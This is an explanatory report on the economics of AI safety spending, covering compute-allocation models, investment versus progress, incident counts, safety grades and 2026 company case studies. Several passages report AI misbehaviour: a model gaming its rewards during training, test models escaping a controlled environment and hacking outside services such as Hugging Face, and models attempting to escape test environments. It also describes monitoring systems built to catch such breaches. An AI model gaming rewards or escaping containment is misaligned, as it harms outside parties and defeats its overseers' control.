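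The better source of extra safety compute depends mainly on who gets the compute that capability research eventually frees up. Taking a unit of compute from research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, but it also delays when customers can use the freed compute. Under the baseline assumptions, it is better to take compute from customers if they will eventually get more than 63.5% of the total, and from research if they won't. It is also better to take it from research, slowing capability work, if research uses more than about 64% of compute to begin with. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

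Not knowing which work counts as safety research matters a great deal. Gan compared fixed rules under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, a rule chosen beforehand did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge. When safety work did advance capability, the rule chosen beforehand could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

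The baseline also assumes that capability research speeds up with the total amount of compute, while safety learning depends only on the share of compute given to safety. A developer that doubled its compute and kept the same shares would reach dangerous capabilities sooner but learn about safety no faster. Extra investment looks harmful in this model only because Gan assumed that safety research gains nothing from more compute. That assumption is too pessimistic for work such as testing large models, but about right for work that depends on people.

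Jones has suggested raising the money from a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to Stanford GSB (2026). Safety funding would then rise automatically with investment. But to raise 1% of US GDP, the tax would have to take more than a third of the roughly $800 billion that large US cloud companies planned to spend in 2026, even if it didn't reduce the number of chips they bought. It would also make compute more expensive, which could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder it is to make more capable systems safe.

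### A break-even test

When nobody knows how much safety research achieves, *break-even analysis* can be used to estimate the least it would have to achieve to be worth its cost. In March 2026 the research organisation RAND applied this method to a $10 billion national programme of research on making AI trustworthy. RAND examined whether the programme could be worthwhile under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026). The $10 billion is about three times the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on all non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

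A simple version of the test shows how small a benefit can justify the spending. If each life is valued at $10 million, the $10 billion programme would break even on ordinary harm if safer medical chatbots, vehicles and machines saved 1,000 people over the years. For catastrophic risk, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total, so the programme would break even if it lowered the chance of all of them dying by three in a million.

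This is a good argument against spending nothing, but almost any research proposal could appear to pass such a test, because no one could check whether a programme had lowered the risk by three in a million. A programme would be a net loss if it raised the risk by any amount, which could happen if its results helped developers build stronger models faster. Break-even analysis is more informative about ordinary harm, because researchers can count deaths and injuries afterwards.

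### Whether money can buy safety

The economist Danial Lashkari raised the most basic doubt about Jones's approach in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. In the pandemic, people knew that staying at home prevented infections, but it is much less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve. Lashkari also questioned whether one can separate safety spending from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. For example, a rule that delays a model by six months might cost a great deal without appearing in any safety budget.

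For comparison, Lashkari put US spending on climate change, a danger whose trends and probabilities are easier to predict, at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He put AI investment at about 1% of GDP. The five largest US spenders plan capital expenditure of about two and a half times that for 2026, though some of it is abroad or unrelated to AI. A safety budget of 1% of GDP would have matched the whole industry's investment on Lashkari's figure, and although it no longer would, it would still equal a very large share of it.

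Uncertainty about the return on safety spending can justify either more spending or less. Lashkari suggested modelling people who distrust any single probability and prepare for the worst one they find plausible. Such people spend more on safety if they are unsure how dangerous AI is, but nothing if they are unsure whether safety research works, because they plan for the case in which it achieves nothing.

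Jones's model has a single spending decision, so it leaves out the value of learning from early spending. A government could fund several kinds of safety research for two years, see which ones make AI models measurably safer, and then decide whether to spend ten times as much. The first grants would be useful even if most of them failed, because the results would inform that decision. This argument is less convincing for catastrophic risk if the AI models that could cause a catastrophe differ greatly from those available for study.

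#### People, chips and the pace of growth

There may also be too few people to do the work. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, estimates that a lack of researchers is the main limit on spending up to about $10 billion a year, above which weak institutions and unclear research directions would become the main limits. The exact figure is a guess, but the shortage of researchers is real. At $500,000 per researcher, $10 billion a year would pay for 20,000 people, 33 times the 604 technical safety researchers counted in 2025. A field that grew that much in a year or two would consist almost entirely of beginners, with few people able to teach them.

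If safety research could use only $10 billion a year, or about 0.03% of US GDP, it would hardly matter whether Jones's model justified spending 1% or 16% of GDP, because both budgets would exceed that limit. It would be more useful to ask how to raise it.

Interest in the field, at least, doesn't seem scarce. More than 3,700 people applied for a policy fellowship that includes the 2026 AI safety fellows, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). But they applied for policy work across several subjects, and wanting to work on safety doesn't mean someone can find out why a model deceives its users. Public money can train people over time. ARI, a US advocacy group, points to the National Institutes of Health, whose grants increased innovation in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. But biotechnology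 took decades to grow, much longer than Gan's 18-month dangerous period.

Developers could also move researchers from their capability teams to safety work. This would immediately add skilled people to safety and slow capability research, but a company under pressure from rivals has a strong reason not to do it. Developers could instead buy compute and have AI agents do more of the safety research, as Anthropic already does. How much of the research agents can do depends on whether people can check their work. If people can't, the shortage will be of skilled reviewers rather than skilled researchers.

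## Investment compared with AI progress, incidents and safety ratings

The race models and the spending models mostly assume that more money brings more capable AI sooner. The record of the past few years allows a rough check on that assumption, on whether incidents have grown along with investment, and on whether richer companies take more care over safety.

### Progress year by year

*Pretraining loss* is one of the few measures of AI progress that go back far enough to compare with investment. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives exact values for several of these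 models. The table sets the losses beside Stanford HAI's investment figures and Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the computing capacity added each quarter has grown.

| Year | Private AI investment | Yearly growth in new computing capacity | Loss of some OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $113 billion (down 22%) | | GPT-3.5: 0.99 |
| 2023 | $104 billion (down 8%) | about 6-fold | GPT-4: 0.91 |
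| 2024 | $151 billion (up 45%) | about 2.5-fold | GPT-4o and o1: 0.904 |
| 2025 | $345 billion (up 128%) | about 2.5-fold | GPT-4.5: 0.876; o3: 0.902 |
| 2026 | No full-year figure yet | about 2.5-fold so far | about 0.76 for a model that solved open mathematical problems |

The columns are barely correlated. Investment fell in 2023, when new computing capacity grew fastest and the loss of OpenAI's models dropped by 0.08. Investment more than doubled in 2025, yet o3 predicted code about as well as GPT-4 had two years earlier. One reason is that funding totals leave out the revenue that cloud companies spend on many of the chips. Another is that money raised in 2025 might not produce a finished model until 2026 or 2027. But with only five years of data, one could find almost any relationship by adjusting the assumed delay.

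In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

More spending on the same methods can't explain this. *Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's loss from its training compute, and they imply diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the remaining removable loss. If 0.50 is removable at first, the first three increases lower the loss by 0.05, 0.045 and about 0.041. A developer that increases its compute at a steady rate should therefore see its progress slow down. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, it would need at least seven tenfold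 increases in the time it used to take for one, which is a ten-millionfold increase, and no developer's budget has grown that fast.

The forum writer gw gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of saved-up research and compute all at once. The loss figures fit this account fairly well, because nearly all of the earlier decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "seven times faster" figure mostly compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining was stuck. Pachocki also credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. If they are right, the investment did help, but only years after OpenAI made it, once someone had worked out what was wrong with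 pretraining.

The data could also be misleading because they come from one company and a small set of test code, and because GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which affects the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

### What loss leaves out

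Loss also leaves out much of the progress made since 2023. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and explains that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Models therefore improved during the period when loss is flat in the table.

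We can get a rough idea of how much it missed from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open models (ones anyone can download) with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall. The same fraction may not apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that METR's researchers think greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

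If AI agents can do useful research, a developer can get more of it by renting more chips, without having to find and train more human researchers. Spending might then affect the pace of progress more directly than it has so far.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is not convinced that AI research explains the speed-up. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's speed-up may have come from making the same change a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four capability measures. The exception allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

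Whether the indexes track useful ability is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they exaggerate it. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, which might explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two capability indexes stayed on theirs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

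Training the final model is also a small part of the cost. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or about 1.6% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026. The rest went to experiments, other models and serving customers. A company that lost half its funding could still afford a training run of that size, but it would have to give up many of the experiments it uses to decide what to train.

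### The United States and China

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this estimate and suggests adding about two months, because American developers often keep their best models internal for a while before releasing them.

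The ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the difference in funding, partly because the private totals leave out the estimated $184 billion that Chinese state funds invested in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 China announced another state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba can also pay for AI development from their own revenue. The ratio also covers only one year, which is a poor measure of what a country has built up. From 2013 to 2025, private investment totaled $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. Including the $184 billion in state funds lowers it to about 2.4 to 1. That comparison is rough, because the periods differ and American government money is still missing, but it is probably more accurate than 23 to 1.

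Compute is a better basis for comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP thinks this should give the US developers a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, a 23-fold advantage would give a lead of about 15 months. A large gap in resources can therefore correspond to a small gap in time. Likewise, a country that halved its developers' compute would lose only about three months of its lead, other things being equal.

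IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of the 13 months through *distillation*, which means training their models on the answers of American models, though the evidence is scarce. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with its models, and that MiniMax alone had collected about 13 million of them. A campaign it attributed to Alibaba in September involved 151 million exchanges.

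Followers also save money by reading published research, copying techniques that someone else has paid to test, and buying specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that without American work to follow, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. It doubts that Chinese developers are simply more efficient, because companies with less compute can run fewer experiments and so seem unlikely to find better methods sooner.

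Money seems to buy a lead, but the lead is short and competitors get some of the benefit. This matters for catastrophic risk because an American investment boom may also speed up Chinese developers who received none of the money. Holding back American models could likewise slow Chinese developers. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies delayed new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

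### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI reports that it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These incidents involve ordinary harm, such as scams that use a celebrity's faked face or chatbots that produce hate speech, so they provide very little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

Incidents rose by 55%, but investment rose faster. The number of users probably did as well, though the figures for users in this table are only assumptions:

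| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| Private AI investment | $151.5 billion | $344.7 billion | +128% |
| Incidents per $1 billion | 1.54 | 1.05 | −32% |
| Users (assumed) | 500 million | 1 billion | +100% |
| Incidents per million users | 0.47 | 0.36 | −22% |

The rate per user falls whenever the number of users grows by more than 55%. This rate is the better guide to whether products are getting safer, while the total better reflects how much harm society has to deal with.

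Incidents per dollar is the least useful of the three comparisons, because most of the money invested in 2025 had not yet produced anything that could hurt someone. The change in this ratio also depends heavily on whether it is measured from 2021 or 2024. In 2021, investors put $145.4 billion into private AI companies and the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents, or less than 0.69 per billion dollars. From 2021 to 2025, incidents per dollar rose by more than half.

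The count also depends on reporting habits. Human editors review each submission to the database, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. Most records come from English-language media and cases that attracted a lot of attention. The editors also keep adding cases from earlier years, so the totals for those years change. The OECD automatically counts incidents in news reports in many languages, and its count averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026. That is about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the database's total for 2025.

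The database could show a rise in incidents even if the true number stayed the same. If there were 1,165 incidents in both years, and 20% of them reached the database in 2024 and 31% in 2025, the recorded number would rise almost exactly as it did. Investment itself could increase the share recorded, since a booming industry attracts more reporters. The share could also fall as incidents become common, because reporters are less likely to cover the thousandth romance scam with a faked video than the first.

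A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey avoids some of this because it doesn't depend on the press. The share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is some evidence that incidents became more frequent at organisations that had them. However, the survey left out China, and companies may never learn of harm to the public.

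Incident counts like these do not measure severity. A chatbot's rude answer and a fraud with thousands of victims can each count as one incident, so the number of incidents could fall while the harm grew.

### Safety grades and company funding

If money improved safety, richer companies might get better safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, and each developer's score is the average of those grades on a scale where an A is 4.0.

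| Company | Grade (score) | Previous grade | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Investors; $141.1 billion by June 2026 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Investors; $40 billion in one round announced in March 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Alphabet, which plans $195–205 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | Its own business; $130–145 billion of capital expenditure planned in 2026 |
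| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | Investors |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | Alibaba |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | SpaceX, its parent company |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | A hedge fund founded it |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | Investors |

Safety ratings follow company wealth only loosely. The top four are all American companies with very large budgets, but xAI failed despite having a very rich parent company, and Alibaba, which is also wealthy, ranked below the top four. Even among the top four, the order does not match their spending, since Meta plans to spend many times what Anthropic does and scored half as well.

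Nine companies are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this pattern. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud are classed as rich and the other three as less so. If grades were unrelated to money, rich companies would still take all of the top four places about 12% of the time. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to wealth. The top four are all American, for instance, and the institute thinks Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

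The grades also measure what companies do and disclose, not how dangerous their models are. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores. Answering is one of the indicators, and it gives the reviewers more evidence of good practice. A large company can more easily spare people to fill in surveys and write safety documents, so some of the apparent effect of money on safety could be an effect on how much companies document and disclose.

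Separating the grades by type of harm weakens the pattern further. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C− and Meta a D−. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI, even the best-funded companies got no higher than a D+. Anthropic and OpenAI got that grade, Google DeepMind got a D, and everyone else got an F.

Of the eight companies graded in both this edition and the previous one, from winter 2025, four received lower grades, three kept the same grade and Meta improved by one step. The industry was raising record sums during this period. This doesn't show that money lowered the grades, because the institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and reviewers may expect more precautions as models become more powerful.

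### Why a correlation would not settle it

Even a strong correlation between investment and AI progress wouldn't show that investment determines how fast AI progresses, because progress also attracts investment. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart of how long a task AI models can complete for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. Developers also compete for the highest score on it.

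If capability doubled every year for reasons unrelated to money, and investors put in $10 billion for each unit of capability they saw, investment and capability would be perfectly correlated. As capability went from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, investment would go from $10 billion to $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion. Yet stopping all investment would have no effect on capability. If investors forecast accurately and based their funding on next year's capability, investment would even rise before capability did.

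The sequence of events fits both explanations. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, and the company announced its $40 billion funding round in March 2025. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026. Progress came before the money each time, but the money then paid for compute that may produce the next round of progress. Most likely, progress and investment each cause the other, but we can't tell from yearly totals how much each contributes.

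The direction of causation is also unclear for safety grades. Money might pay for better precautions, but a reputation for caution might also help a company raise money, especially from investors who worry about lawsuits. Anthropic's founders were already concerned about safety when they started the company, so their priorities can't be a result of its wealth.

A more convincing test would need the money or compute to change for some unrelated reason. American restrictions on chips come close, because politicians decide how much compute Chinese developers can get. If the United States cuts off the computing capacity these developers rent abroad and their progress slows, that would be decent evidence that compute matters, except that Anthropic and OpenAI are blocking distillation at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which was responsible. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90–99%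 cut in the data that distillers collect.

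## What AI companies did when safety cost them money

We can't tell from yearly totals whether richer companies take more care, but we can look at what developers did when a precaution would have taken compute, staff or time, or lost them sales. Most of the cases concern catastrophic risk, or the testing and monitoring meant to prevent it. The accounts come mainly from the companies themselves, unnamed insiders and critics, none of whom are neutral.

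### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing resources it had at the time. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

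Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and publicly urged OpenAI's staff to change the company's culture. Fortune reported that OpenAI folded the team into its broader research. Several people gave accounts of the dispute over chips, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much compute the team received, though people who lost that dispute may remember it unfairly.

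The promise also became easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered only the compute the company had in 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and 300 a year later. The pledge would still have been 20 units, or less than 7% of the new total. That is close to the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported using for safety in 2026. So growth alone doesn't seem to protect a safety budget, since other teams will usually want the new chips too, however many the company buys.

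### Dropped tests and faster releases

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop checking before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. It would rely instead on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use the models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). This removes a step before each launch, but OpenAI would learn about manipulation only after someone had tried it.

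OpenAI also changed its safety rules that month to let it "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Critics had accused the company of lowering its standards to release models faster and of publishing its safety test results late, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI replied that it would not make such adjustments lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". The change made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on its rivals' precautions, as race models assume.

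*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by aidatumpoint, reports that in 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". This is better evidence than the critics' accusations because Chen was in charge of the work, but it doesn't establish that any model got less testing. A company that releases models twice as often may change half as much each time, and it can automate some of its tests. Faster releases are more worrying for tests that take a fixed time however small the change, such as watching for several weeks how a model behaves when employees use it.

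### Anthropic's freeze in spring 2026

Anthropic slowed some of its own work before the incidents that made AI safety front-page news in the summer of 2026. In February, it threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, because it had been making new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

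A security drive that began the same month took roughly 150 engineers away from product work, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

This account comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company published it on August 31, a month after disclosing that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, so it had a reason to advertise its earlier caution. But the account includes some unflattering details, such as Anthropic's admission that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments. If the account is accurate, the company gave up product work for safety without a public scandal forcing it to. It also had a commercial reason, since better security protects its models from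 theft.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked into several outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules.

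On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and customer products continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

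OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" in its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but did not say how much staff or compute it moved. Experts told Forlini that investigating the incident probably took $4 million to $15 million of compute. OpenAI spent an average of about $45 million a day on compute in 2025, so that estimate equals two to eight hours of its compute spending.

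#### What the monitoring costs

The new monitoring will cost far more than the investigation, because OpenAI has to pay for it for as long as the company trains and tests such models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine what the model did and why. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

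OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because a model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward. If inference takes half the compute in a training run, monitoring all of it adds about 10% to the cost of the run.

Even if OpenAI monitored everything it did, its chips could still do five sixths as much work. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that doubling a developer's compute adds a little over three months to its lead, so losing a sixth would shorten the lead by less than a month. That seems a small sacrifice for catching a model in the middle of an attack. Constantin reported that OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the company must pay for it itself.

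Because monitoring costs a fixed percentage of research spending, a developer with ten times the compute would spend ten times as much on monitoring. But the percentage doesn't shrink as the company gets richer, so a rival that skips monitoring keeps the same proportional advantage at any size.

#### Anthropic and Meta in August

A company's statements about slowing down are a poor guide to how much it slowed down. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down. Twelve days after that report, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability. Anthropic presented this as fixing specific problems, while OpenAI described its own two-week pause as pacing the development of AI.

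Meta seems to have pressed ahead while OpenAI paused. The payments news site PYMNTS headlined its report on the pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta could afford to wait, and it had received a similar warning. Its own models had tried to escape from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

A headline is weak evidence of what Meta decided, but if it is right, Meta didn't pause even though it was rich and had been warned. Meta was also behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In the laboratory races, the people who fell behind were the ones who turned to unsafe development, and Meta's reported decision fits that pattern.

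#### How long Astra waited

On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after concluding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

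The short wait could mean OpenAI hurried, or four weeks could have been enough to build the safeguards. OpenAI has continued to hold models back since then. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases.

### Anthropic's call to slow down

On September 12, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, though he wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new Opus model that it called its most powerful yet. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The rest of the plan required other companies or governments to participate. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing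 commercial advantage".

That phrase suggests how much Anthropic was willing to give up on its own. Amodei was asking for a common rule, like the one in Gan's race model, that would let every developer slow down without losing its place.

Critics have proposed different motives. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by only 45%, and that the new Opus model would restore its momentum. If he is right, the release met a commercial need, but the call to slow down is harder to explain as self-interest, since a trailing company gains less from a slowdown.

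The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without the government's help, Anthropic had to decide how much to slow down by itself.

#### What Anthropic told investors

In the filing for its share sale that autumn, Anthropic gave investors another reason, besides its dependence on new models for revenue, to expect it to move fast. As Mowshowitz read the filing, Anthropic's business plan centred on "closing the loop", or using AI to build its successors, and the company warned that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Yet Amodei had written in September that companies should pursue this very carefully, if at all. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that flaws in models built this way could pass to their successors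 and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

We should be careful about inferring intentions from a document of this kind, because companies often list every risk they can think of before they sell shares, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida told CBS News. The warnings protect Anthropic if something goes wrong, but they don't commit it to preventing anything. Still, people who bought the shares had been warned about both the danger and the pressure to release. David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

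### Anthropic's delay after its share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks, or longer if necessary, to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

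The transfers involve well over 100 experienced engineers, a small share of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees but a large number compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted there in March. Even if that count was far too low, as Anthropic said, the transfers could substantially increase safety work, particularly if a shortage of skilled people is the main obstacle.

Some news reports treated separate delays as one. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next training run, paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its safeguards against misuse, and limited its employees' use of a new model while it tested the model further. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei called these delays "costly" but gave no amount. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release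 of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had meanwhile continued to update its most capable models.

Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei argued six weeks is a substantial delay, because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. How much Anthropic loses depends on what the others do. It may lose customers for good if OpenAI releases a better model during those six weeks, but if OpenAI also waits, most of the sales will just come later.

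Anthropic was more hesitant to act on its second proposal. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try waiting only 14 days.

The promise about evaluators has also weakened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's promise on September 12, apparently within hours. This is good evidence that rivals can push each other towards safer practices. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but thought the agreements gave evaluators less access than an employee has. He later wrote that neither company was giving evaluators everything it had promised, because it is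 expensive and might expose trade secrets (Mowshowitz).

### What moved each decision

The July incident clearly influenced OpenAI. The company's announcement named the incident and Astra's hacking ability as the two developments behind the new safeguards, although it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to have adequate safeguards during development if a model reached the Critical level. It didn't yet know which model would reach that level or how much money would be at stake. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if rivals did, but the company doesn't seem to have used that exception in August.

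Mowshowitz offered a less flattering explanation, guessing that OpenAI's new training methods were producing so much visible misbehaviour that the company could no longer ignore it. A model that attacks other companies is hard to sell, so part of the pause may have been ordinary product development. This would also explain why OpenAI provided the chips for monitoring in 2026 but not for Superalignment in 2024. The monitoring dealt with a problem the company already had, whereas Superalignment was working on AI that did not exist yet.

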